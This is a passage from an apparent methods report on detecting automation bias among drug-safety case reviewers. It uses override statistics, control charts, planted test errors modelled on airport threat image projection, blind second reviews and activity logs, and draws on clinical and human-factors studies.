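The acceptance figure also covers only the notes physicians kept, and on average they kept the AI's note in 29% of sessions. If they start keeping drafts they would once have thrown away, reliance has grown even if the share of unchanged text stays level. Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians may have become more efficient, learned to give the software better material, or started using it for different kinds of visit. The researchers did not check whether the accepted text was right, so overtrust is also possible.

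(It also matters what counts as "using" a draft. In a Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI's draft in 529 of 919 replies, but in 302 of those they kept no more than a tenth of its text.)

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* shows the value of a comparison group. The average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians began using AI, but it also fell from 1.27 to 1.23 among physicians without AI, and the study could not confirm a difference between the two trends.

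*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tracked radiology readers' agreement with AI while the models stayed fixed. Eight readers at two National Health Service trusts in Britain accepted or rejected AI findings on stored chest X-rays. Each reader judged 18 cases at a time, ten times over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site and rose at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias.

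Neither vendor updated its model during the study, so better AI can't explain the rise. A run of easy cases is also unlikely, because readers at the same site did not all see the same cases at the same time. But the researchers had no reference standard for the agreement test. The readers may have begun to accept more wrong findings, or they may have stopped rejecting right ones. (Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform.)

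Attitudes can also change quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports two surveys that a radiology department gave its staff six months apart. The share who said the algorithm made them feel more secure in their reporting rose from 46% to 78%, while support for keeping it fell from 62% to 56%. Neither figure measures how often staff followed the algorithm when it was wrong.

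Reliance can also decline. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians overrode more than half of medication alerts and became less likely to accept them as alerts became more frequent.

Most evaluations don't collect the data that would show either trend. Naye and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of AI decision support in primary care, which ran for one month to a year. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, although one described routine internal checks that compared the algorithm with clinicians' decisions.

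### Separating the possible causes

A company can learn more if it starts measuring before the tool goes live. For a few weeks, the AI could label incoming cases while reviewers assess the same cases without seeing its output. Scoring both against a reference standard gives the AI's error rate and the reviewers' unaided error rate. The first months of live use then provide a starting false acceptance rate, although reviewers may be unusually careful with a new tool.

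The company also needs a stable set of test cases with settled answers and stored AI outputs, some of them wrong. These outputs stay the same when the live model changes, so a new model's output can't be the reason if reviewers start missing more errors. Reviewers would remember cases they had already seen, so each round needs a fresh batch of similar difficulty, matched by type of error as well as type of case. Beck and colleagues' participants were much better at catching simple slips than errors of definition, so a batch with a few more simple slips would make reviewers look more careful than before.

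Stored errors go out of date as models improve. When the company replaces them, it should use the old and new batches side by side for at least one round. Otherwise it won't know whether a jump in the results came from the reviewers or from the new batch.

Every AI output should have a record of the model version, the prompt, any thresholds and the medical dictionary version. CIOMS includes traceability and version control in its chapter on governance. The underlying data also have to be kept long enough to investigate a change. In the X-ray project, the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late. Luis and colleagues could therefore report on image quality and the stability of the AI's findings at only one of the two sites.

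With these records, the four explanations for a falling override rate should look different:

| What changed | AI error rate, from independent checks | Share of errors caught on stored test cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model improved | Falls after a new version | Steady |
| The cases became easier | Falls overall, steady within each case type | Steady |
| The staff changed | Steady | Differs between old and new staff, steady for each person |
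| Checking lapsed | Steady | Falls for the same people |

Real data will be messier, since several of these can happen in the same quarter. A regression can help to separate them by estimating the chance that a reviewer catches a given error:

log-odds of a catch = baseline + trend × month + effect of model version + effect of case type + reviewer's own level

The trend shows whether the same reviewers catch fewer errors of a similar kind over time. Luis and colleagues used a simpler model of this sort for agreement, with a separate starting level for each reader and a common trend across sessions. If the whole company switches to a new AI model in the same month that reviewers become careless, regression cannot separate the two effects. The stored test cases still can, provided that reviewers treat them like ordinary work.

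### How many errors a control chart needs

A control chart plots a result month by month, with limits that show how far chance alone would normally move it. For overtrust, the most useful result to plot is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers reject (one minus the false acceptance rate).

Suppose a team usually catches 80% of errors and reviews 50 known errors a month. The standard error of its monthly catch rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. A chart's lower limit is usually three standard errors below the normal value, which is about 63% here. Catching 31 or fewer of the 50 would therefore trigger an alarm. If nothing had changed, this would happen by chance about once in 400 months.

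Because the chart gives so few false alarms, it is slow to detect moderate changes. If the true catch rate drops to 60%, there is a 66% chance of an alarm in any given month. If it drops to 70%, the chance is only 14%, and the alarm will take about seven months on average. During that time, the team will be missing 50% more errors than it used to.

The sample size here is the number of known errors, not the number of cases. If 3% of labels are wrong, someone would have to recheck about 1,670 randomly chosen cases to find 50 errors.

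Monthly charts for individual reviewers are much less useful. With five known errors a month, the standard error is about 18 points and the lower limit is about 26%, so a reviewer triggers an alarm only if she catches one error or none. If her true catch rate has fallen to 50%, that will happen in only 19% of months. A manager who ignores the limits and reacts to any low score will raise false alarms, because a reviewer who still catches 80% of errors will score 60% or less in about a quarter of months.

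Pooling the same reviewer's results over a year helps. She would handle 60 known errors in that time, and her lower limit would be just under 65%. That is about as precise as the team's monthly figure, but it comes too late to stop a problem that began in January.

Pooling across people is faster but can hide an individual who has stopped checking. If one of ten reviewers accepts everything and the others continue to catch 80%, the team's expected catch rate is 72%, well above the limit. Some people may work this way. Among 207 clinicians who edited AI-drafted notes, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified four who left the drafts almost untouched and 28 who rewrote them heavily. The four may have had excellent drafts, but an average over all 207 would not have shown that their editing was unusual.

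A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting a small but lasting decline because it carries evidence forward from month to month. The company first chooses a decline worth detecting, such as a halving of the odds of a catch, which would take the catch rate from 80% to 67%. Each error then changes a running score that can't go below zero:

- A missed error adds ln(0.333/0.2), or 0.51.
- A caught error subtracts ln(0.8/0.667), or 0.18.

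In a normal month, with 40 catches and 10 misses, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the score stays low. In a month with 33 catches and 17 misses, the score rises by about 2.7. Three such months in a row would never raise an alarm on the ordinary chart, because the catch rate would be 66% each time. The CUSUM score, however, would reach about 8. Those 150 results are about 3,000 times as likely if the catch rate is 67% as if it is 80%.

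The chart can also account for how hard each error is to catch. If reviewers normally catch 95% of mistyped doses but only 50% of missing hospital stays, failing to catch a mistyped dose adds 0.64 to the score and failing to catch a missing hospital stay adds 0.29. Luis and colleagues used a chart of this type, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to monitor the AI's findings rather than the readers. They simulated 5,000 runs with no real change to find an alarm threshold that the score would cross by chance only about 5% of the time. A drug company could set its threshold in the same way.

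### When overrides serve as evidence of accuracy

Estimating the AI's accuracy from reviewers' routine overrides takes less work than finding known errors, but the estimate rises when reviewers miss more of the AI's errors.

Suppose a model makes 300 errors in 10,000 labels, so its true accuracy is 97%, and reviewers never override a correct label. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they override 240 labels and the model looks 97.6% accurate. If they catch only 20%, they override 60 labels and it looks 99.4% accurate. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 20%, a manager who tracked only the override rate would believe that the AI's error rate had fallen from 2.4% to 0.6%.

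Now suppose the company has decided to halve human review once measured accuracy passes 99%, and it has just passed that threshold because inattentive reviewers overrode fewer labels. Reviewers will then see only about 150 of the model's 300 errors. If they still catch 20% of the errors they see, they will override about 30 labels. Dividing those overrides by all 10,000 cases will make accuracy appear to have risen again, to 99.7%, even though the model still makes 300 errors and 270 of them now go uncorrected.

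The company can measure missed errors without relying on reviewers' own corrections by checking a random sample of accepted labels against the source documents. In 500 accepted labels, the checker should find about 3 errors if reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors, and about 12 if they catch 20%. That difference is large enough to notice, and the check also gives the company a much better estimate of the AI's accuracy.

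In clinical research, *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* similarly treats the fall in revisions among AI users as a sign that AI did not harm documentation quality. That may be true, but revisions would also fall if reviewers had begun to read the notes less carefully.

Whether clinicians use a draft is some evidence of its quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to look for errors in 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The software found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians tended to choose better drafts, but a company that counted every used draft as correct would have missed 36 errors. A few kinds of error, including failures to refer a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts,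 although 132 drafts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

An error that a reviewer accepts can also become source material for the AI. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for an April 2026 workshop, Lee calls this "laundered history". A physician signs an AI-written note that omits a symptom, and the AI treats the note as confirmed when it writes the next summary. The same could happen in the case of the man with the migraine tablet. If a later summary draws on the approved narrative instead of the doctor's form, it will also omit the hospital stay, and the two texts will appear to confirm each other.

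### Skill when the AI is absent

Catch rates may fall because reviewers still look for errors but have lost the ability to recognise them. The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI for routine use and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

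The result is worrying, but other changes could explain it. The study had no control group, and Sánchez notes that the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could have contributed. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

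Later papers are similarly cautious about the finding. A published comment, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, says that AI may change how endoscopists behave but advises care in interpreting the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, says that evidence is scarce on whether endoscopists improve or lose skill over time.

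Drug safety reviewers may be less prone to losing skill than people who look for small growths on moving images, which takes constant practice. Recognising that a two-night hospital stay makes a case serious depends on knowing a rule. The risk may be greater in coding and causality assessment, which depend more on judgment. A company could check for lost skill by including some cases without AI output in each round of stored tests. If a reviewer does as well as ever on those cases but misses more of the AI's errors, she has probably begun to rely on the tool too much. If she does worse on both, she may need practice or training, and telling her to trust the AI less won't restore the skill.

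## Can planted errors and blind second reviews show whether reviewers are checking?

To calculate a catch rate, a company needs a set of known AI errors. It can plant errors among the cases, or have a second person re-read a sample to find naturally occurring ones. It can also leave the AI output off some cases to see how reviewers do without it. The best evidence on planting comes from airports, which have shown baggage screeners fake weapons for more than twenty years.

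### Fake weapons in real luggage

In 1990 the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to improve airport security by paying more attention to the people who do the work. One result was threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes trials planned in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila to find out whether fake threats would keep screeners alert and whether supervisors could use the scores to judge individual screeners. A version for carry-on bags was about to reach checkpoints in June 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

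Airports that use the system typically add fake threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener reports one, a message immediately shows that it was fake, and she examines the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few.

The scores do reflect real ability. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners saw at one airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone finds 90% of real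 threats.

It is less clear that fake threats make people better at finding real ones. The average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same pictures before. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes some supporting evidence from a laboratory experiment with simulated security cameras. Participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and fewer when threats were more frequent. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts once the extra threats stop.

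Screeners can also recognise some of the fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and found something unrealistic in 34% of them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images where the machine had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had placed the threat in a bag. A screener who learns to spot bad fakes will score well without getting better at finding real guns.

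### From luggage to case review

In drug safety, CIOMS suggests a similar exercise to combat automation bias and complacency. A company could use mock data, or inject simulated false positives for reviewers to check in a training environment. CIOMS doesn't specify how many errors to plant or how to score the results. False positives are also an odd example to use for seriousness assessment, where the more dangerous mistake is a false negative, a serious case that the AI labels "non-serious".

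CIOMS supports this suggestion with a two-page JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024). The commentary argues that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard and suggests design strategies to support it. It is a general argument about health care, so it can't show that planted errors work in case processing. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, similarly recommends training hospital doctors with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations, but only as one item in a list of training methods.

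*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account. In a reliance drill, organisers secretly put a mistake into someone's AI output to see whether they reject it, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. The organisers choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check whether it caused harm, and help people who failed. In the paper's medical example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important planted error. The software stops the doctor from sending that draft.

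One planted error per thousand cases is too few to measure how well a reviewer checks, so drills at this rate are better used as occasional reminders. A safety reviewer who handles 40 cases a day would see a planted error about every 25 working days, and would need more than a decade to see a hundred. Hunter and colleagues would flag a doctor as potentially over-reliant after a single failure, but someone who catches 80% of errors will fail one drill in five.

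Reviewers know they are being tested in training, so planted errors there show whether they can recognise a mistake. Only planted errors in live work show whether they look for mistakes when they are busy. A reviewer who catches 95% of planted errors in training and 60% at work probably knows the rules but isn't opening the attachments. If she catches 60% in both, she may not know the seriousness criteria well enough.

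Live tests carry more risk. Hunter and colleagues would allow them only where the organisers are confident they can stop a drill before it does serious harm, and would never run one in nuclear command. Live tests are much safer in case review, because a company usually has days to withdraw a test case. Nobody seems to have published results from a live programme in drug safety, so the design below draws on examples from airports and medicine.

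### Planting wrong seriousness labels

Suppose ten reviewers each handle 40 cases a day, or 8,000 a month in total. The company adds 100 test cases a month, half with a wrong label and half with a right one. Test cases then make up a little over 1% of the queue, near the bottom of the airport range.

Without correctly labelled test cases, a reviewer who recognised a test would know that its label was wrong. These cases also let the company measure false overrides. Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity or bias for their screeners because they had no usable count of false alarms.

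Inserting complete, prepared cases is better than changing the labels on real ones. Some airport systems similarly show an image of an entire bag, which lets staff remove unconvincing images beforehand. A prepared case also can't delay a real patient's report.

The most realistic errors to plant are ones the tool has made. The company can copy closed cases in which somebody later found a wrong label, then change the names, dates and other identifying details. These copies will overrepresent errors that people find easily, so the company should add harder ones, such as missing a hospital stay mentioned on the last page of a form. A language model can produce errors with little effort. Hunter and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to mislead its user, and it gave a wrong answer to a question about heart sounds, with a plausible explanation. But the prompt asked for an explanation "as convincing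 as possible", and a tool's accidental errors may be easier or harder to spot than these deliberate ones.

People outside the team should confirm from the source documents that a planted label is wrong before the case is used. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the researchers designed unsafe AI recommendations to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel of specialists validated them. Planted errors about seriousness can usually be held to a stricter standard than seeming wrong to most clinicians.

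Most of the 50 wrong labels should be "non-serious". They should cover several seriousness criteria, because if they all involve hospitalization, reviewers will learn to search for the word "hospital". The location of the evidence also affects the result. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors when the decisive fact is in the email and 40% when it is in an attachment. If the planted errors are split evenly, the catch rate will be 65%. But if 80% of the tool's natural errors involve attachments, reviewers are catching only 50% of them. The company should report the two catch rates separately and weight them by how often each kind of error occurs naturally.

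Planting errors also makes errors more common, which could make reviewers more alert because of the low-prevalence effect. The test may therefore overstate how well they normally check, and more so when the tool is more accurate. At a natural error rate of 3%, the 8,000 cases contain 240 wrong labels, and 50 planted errors make little difference. At 0.5%, the cases contain only 40 wrong labels, and the planted errors more than double the total.

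Test cases should arrive at unpredictable times throughout the year. If the company plants errors only for two weeks every spring, it will learn only how reviewers work in those two weeks. Cormier and Fobes planned to study what happened when screeners saw fewer fake threats, but their plan contains no results. A drug company could stop planting errors for a few months and use second reviews to check whether reviewers miss more natural errors, although it would need many cases to detect anything but a large change.

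### Scoring and debriefing

A reviewer catches a planted error if she finds the fact that makes the label wrong and therefore corrects the label or sends the case to someone else. A reviewer who changes every doubtful label to "serious" will correct many planted errors without finding that fact, so scoring should take into account the reason she gives.

Individual scores need far more data than this programme provides in a month. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the test wasn't too easy. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

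new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the original reliability and k is the new number of items divided by the old number. Each of the ten reviewers gets five planted errors a month, so k is 0.05 and the predicted reliability is about 0.10. If reviewers vary as much as screeners do, about 90% of the variation in their monthly scores will be noise. Each reviewer would need 20 months to reach 100 planted errors. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before scores have consequences for individuals. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 fake threats at their airport.

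Airport screeners get immediate feedback, which helps them learn, but in case review it would also teach people what test cases look like. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener may think a bag is safe after seeing a message that it contains no fake threat. A monthly debrief avoids both problems. It should show the sentence in the source that decides each case. It should also include correct labels that reviewers changed, because Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can otherwise make people too suspicious of AI.

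At the debrief, the company can also ask reviewers to pick out the test cases from a list of recent cases. If they do better than chance, some clue is giving the test cases away. The airport researchers asked screeners about clues outside the image, such as a noise or a short delay, and found none. In a safety database, the clue might be an unusual case number or a reporter with no telephone number.

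A hundred test cases a month, at four minutes each, take about seven hours of the team's time, so the delay to real work is small. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend drills in an emergency. In case review, it would be better if only a coordinator could suspend the tests, and did so rarely. If reviewers could switch them off whenever they were busy, the tests would miss the hours when reviewers are most likely to stop checking.

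The damage to staff trust may be harder to limit. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees will feel anxious if they could be tricked at any moment, and advise organisers to monitor morale. Managers lose little by telling reviewers about the programme in advance, since the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study also knew about the fake threats. Reviewers will have more reason to resent the programme if managers use a few misses against them.

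### Planting errors in summaries

The company can plant an invention by adding a false statement to a summary or changing a detail, such as "moderate" to "severe". Omissions need more care, because deleting a sentence from a finished summary can leave an obvious gap. The company does better to remove the fact from the model's copy of the source, have the model write the summary, and give the reviewer the complete source. The summary will then read smoothly without, for example, the doctor's line about two nights on a ward.

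Omissions should make up a good share of the planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI systems searched for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The study tested AI systems on research papers, but a test made up only of invented statements would probably be too easy for human reviewers too.

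Each summary should contain only one planted error, and experts should first check the rest of the summary against the source. AI-written summaries often already omit several facts, and a reviewer who restores one of these deserves credit even if she misses the planted error. As with the 12-fact checklist, an omission counts as caught only if the version she approves includes the missing fact.

The company also has to know whether she used the summary, because a reviewer who never opened it hasn't caught the error in it. In the trial where researchers put errors into a language model's advice to 44 physicians, only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

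Debriefing reviewers matters more when the planted error is an invented fact than when it is a wrong label. Hakim and colleagues warned that a reviewer may later remember an invented fact as true, even after correcting it. Using fictional patients reduces that risk, because a false memory about one can't affect a real case.

### Keeping test cases out of the safety database

If a test case is mistaken for a real one, it could be reported to a regulator or counted in the statistics for a real drug. The simplest protection is to keep test cases in a separate database that looks the same to the reviewer. If the company has to use the live system, every case needs a marker, hidden from reviewers, that identifies it as test or real. The submission software should block test cases and any case whose marker is missing or unreadable. A technical fault would then delay a real report, which staff will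 notice, instead of releasing a false one.

A named person outside the review team should keep the list of test cases and check daily that every case put into the system has been taken out. Test cases must also stay out of duplicate detection, the AI's training data, and its accuracy figures. No one should send follow-up questions to a test case's invented reporter.

The company can withdraw a test case as soon as the reviewer finishes it. If the reviewer misses the error, the company can instead send the case on to the physician to see whether she catches it, then withdraw the case before submission.

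### What thirty catches prove

Suppose that a team catches all 30 errors in its first round of tests. If the true miss rate is m, and each error is equally likely to get through, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 errors this gives 9.5%, so a team with this result could still be missing nearly one error in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives almost the same answer.

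| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The top row shows the result for three errors because 30 errors split among ten reviewers gives each reviewer three. Catching all three is almost no evidence of how well an individual reviewer checks. If the team had missed two of the 30, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 20%.

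Even these bounds apply only to errors like the planted ones. Catching 300 mistyped dates is very little evidence that a team also notices missing hospital stays.

### Reading a random sample again

A blind second review checks for errors the tool itself made, so reviewers have no planted errors to recognise. Software draws a random sample of finished cases, including both those where reviewers accepted the AI label and those where they changed it. A second reviewer sees the source documents, but not the AI label, the AI-written narrative or the first reviewer's decision, and records a label and the fact that supports it. If the AI label and the two reviewers' labels don't all agree, a third person decides from the source documents, without knowing who chose which label.

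Hiding the narrative is as important as hiding the label, because both may depend on the same omission.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar exercise for companies that use AI to do AI research. They would look back at random samples of AI-generated work and record what human review each item had received, how much AI had helped the reviewer, how severe any defects were, and how long each defect took to find. In drug safety, a delay in finding a defect can make a company miss a 15-day deadline, so a weekly sample is more useful than a quarterly one.

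The cost depends on how rare the errors are. A company that wants about 30 natural AI errors has to re-read this many cases:

| AI error rate | Cases to re-read | Time at four minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 67 hours |
| 1% | 3,000 | 200 hours |
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 400 hours |

Thirty errors still give only a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. If the first reviewers accepted 6 of them, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could be from about 8% to 39%.

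The company can re-read fewer cases if it samples more heavily from the kinds that are more likely to be mislabeled. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 cases have long attachments, and that these contain 200 of the 300 wrong labels. Re-reading 300 of these 2,000 cases would turn up about 30 errors. The company still needs a smaller sample of the other 8,000 cases to learn about the remaining 100 errors. It then has to weight the results so that the cases with long attachments don't count for more than their share.

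The second reviewer makes mistakes too. For *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts used a standard scoring guide to assess AI-assisted social science research, without knowing how the system had been set up. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers should agree more on seriousness labels than on judgments about research, but they are unlikely to agree perfectly.

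The most damaging mistakes are the ones both reviewers make. Suppose the AI gets 30 labels wrong. The first reviewer catches 20 and accepts 10, and the second reviewer catches 5 of those 10. The other 5 look correct because all three answers agree. The company will count 25 AI errors, including 5 that the first reviewer accepted, and report a false acceptance rate of 20% when it is really 33%. Both reviewers are especially likely to miss errors buried in long attachments. Planting a few errors in the second reviewer's cases would show how often she misses errors.

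One clear advantage of a second review over planting errors is that it finds real errors in patients' cases, and the company can correct them.

### Leaving the AI output off some cases

Neither planted errors nor second reviews show how many of the errors that reviewers missed they would also have made without AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so measuring it requires evidence of how people perform without AI.

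A company can get that evidence by hiding the AI output on a random 5% of cases. The software stores the AI's label, but the reviewer reads the source and enters her own. Any AI-written narrative must also be hidden so that she works unaided. Later, an assessor who doesn't know which reviewers saw AI output determines the correct label for all of these cases and for a comparison sample of assisted ones.

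The most useful comparison covers only the cases that the AI got wrong. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of these cases when they can't see the AI's answer and 30% when they can. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company needs about 62 AI errors in each group. That requires about 2,070 cases per group if the AI's error rate is 3%, or about 12,400 if it is 0.5%. The ten reviewers would do about 400 unaided cases a month, so the study would take five months even at the 3% error rate.

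Withholding also loses some of the time the tool was meant to save. If the tool saves 20 minutes a case, as in the GPT-4 trial, hiding every pre-filled field on 400 cases a month would add about 133 hours of work. Hiding only the seriousness label and the narrative should add much less.

Reviewing cases without the AI's label can remove a safeguard, since the AI sometimes notices what a person misses. To keep that safeguard, the company can show the reviewer the AI's label after she records her own, and have someone resolve any disagreement before the case moves on. It then uses her original label for the measurement and the final label for the case.

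Unlike a planted error, a missing label can't be hidden from the reviewer. She may read an unaided case with special care because it is unusual, which would exaggerate the AI's harmful influence. If she has lost skill after years of working with the tool, the comparison will understate that influence, and the two groups of cases may look alike because she does badly in both. Comparing her unaided results with those from before the tool's launch would help separate these explanations.

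Test cases make the comparison much less work because the company already knows the right answers. If ten reviewers each judge 13 prepared cases, with a wrong AI label on about half and no label on the rest, the company gets about 65 judgments of each kind. It should collect somewhat more, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar. Each case should appear with the label for some reviewers and without it for others, so that a few difficult cases don't distort the result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, recommends expert-checked synthetic cases as a safe way to test how clinicians respond to AI before they use it on patients.

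Hunter and colleagues propose a trial that would also test the drills themselves. At least 150 or so medical students, split into three groups, would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and the third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback on whether they had caught them. Questions with planted errors would not count towards the score. If students with AI advice did worse than those without it on some questions, and the drill narrowed that gap, that would be some evidence that planted errors change behaviour as well as measure it. If the drill group scored lower overall than the group with only AI advice, its students might have learned to distrust good advice.

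## What can activity logs and second AI models add?

Planted errors and second reviews cover only a small share of a company's cases. Activity logs can cover all of them with little extra effort, because the review software can record what reviewers do as they work. A second AI model can also check every case. Neither method proves that a reviewer has accepted a wrong output, but both can help a company decide which cases to read again.

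Safety databases generally keep a history of who changed which field and when. A reviewer who accepts the AI's label without opening the attachment changes nothing, so this history is least useful where overtrust is most likely. The company may have to ask its vendor to also record how long reviewers spend and which documents they open, and it may have no template to follow. In general medicine, for example, *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026) notes that there are no established standards for audit trails of AI-written notes.

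Every trace of this kind has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| What the log records | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time on a long case | She didn't read it | She had read it earlier, or in another window |
| Attachment never opened | She relied on the AI's label | The reporter's email had already settled the matter |
| Edits only to minor fields | She fixes what is easy to see | The tool gets the important fields right |
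| AI summary almost unchanged | She approved it unread | The draft was good |
| Long run of acceptances | She has stopped checking | The tool is accurate, or the cases were easy |

A short review time is stronger evidence than a long one about whether a reviewer read the whole form. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who accepts a label 15 seconds after opening a 900-word form can't have read all of it. But a case may stay open for 20 minutes only because the reviewer was interrupted.

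Faster work can also be exactly what the company paid for. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (2025) found that clinicians who used to spend more than 3.4 minutes per visit on a patient's chart saved 49 seconds once they had AI summaries. (Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people picked for being slow in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.)

Long runs of acceptances are more common than one might expect, even when reviewers make no mistakes. If 3% of labels are wrong and reviewers catch every error without changing any correct label, a team handling 8,000 cases a month will make 240 overrides. About 5% of those overrides will be followed by at least 100 acceptances in a row (0.97^100), which is about 11 such runs a month.

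The usual measure for summaries is edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements between the draft and the final text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that it is commonly used in research on AI-drafted replies to patients. But edit distance is a poor guide to whether a reviewer caught an error, because moving a paragraph can change fifty words, while restoring a missing hospital stay ("two nights on a ward") adds only five.

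Measures of unchanged wording also need a baseline. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with or without an AI suggestion, and measured how much their text resembled the suggestion. They compared the unaided answers with the same suggestion because two accounts of one story will share some words anyway. Two accounts of one drug reaction will share even more words. The researchers had also removed any errors from the suggestions, so the overlap measured how much AI text people adopted, not how much they overtrusted it.

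### Opening the source without seeing the error

The best evidence that activity logs can indicate overtrust comes from experiments in which researchers logged people's behaviour and knew which AI outputs were wrong. None of these experiments involved drug safety reviewers.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students prescribed for simulated patients. One medicine on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient, and the software logged whether the student opened the drug reference that explained why. In some scenarios, the alert system missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one.

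With these faulty alerts, students who didn't open the relevant page were more likely to miss the danger and to obey the false warning. But 46% missed the danger despite opening the page, compared with 35% when the alerts were switched off.

Reading time was a weaker clue. Students who missed the danger spent 24.7% of their time in the drug reference, and those who caught it spent 28.4%. That gap is too small to identify a careless individual. The share also fell from 33.6% to 19.5% when the scenarios grew from three medicines to eight, so a company should compare reviewers only on cases of similar length.

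Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found the same problem among engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults correctly for several rounds and then got one wrong. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and a log of opened documents would not have identified it in any of the 11.

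The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. In the earlier rounds, when the aid was right, the two groups had spent about the same time, so their routine logs would not have shown who would later miss the error. The pharmacists in the eye-tracking study also took longer over wrong advice. This suggests that how much longer a reviewer spends on wrong outputs than on right ones is a better measure than average speed. The company can calculate this difference only for known errors, so it should use the planted test cases.

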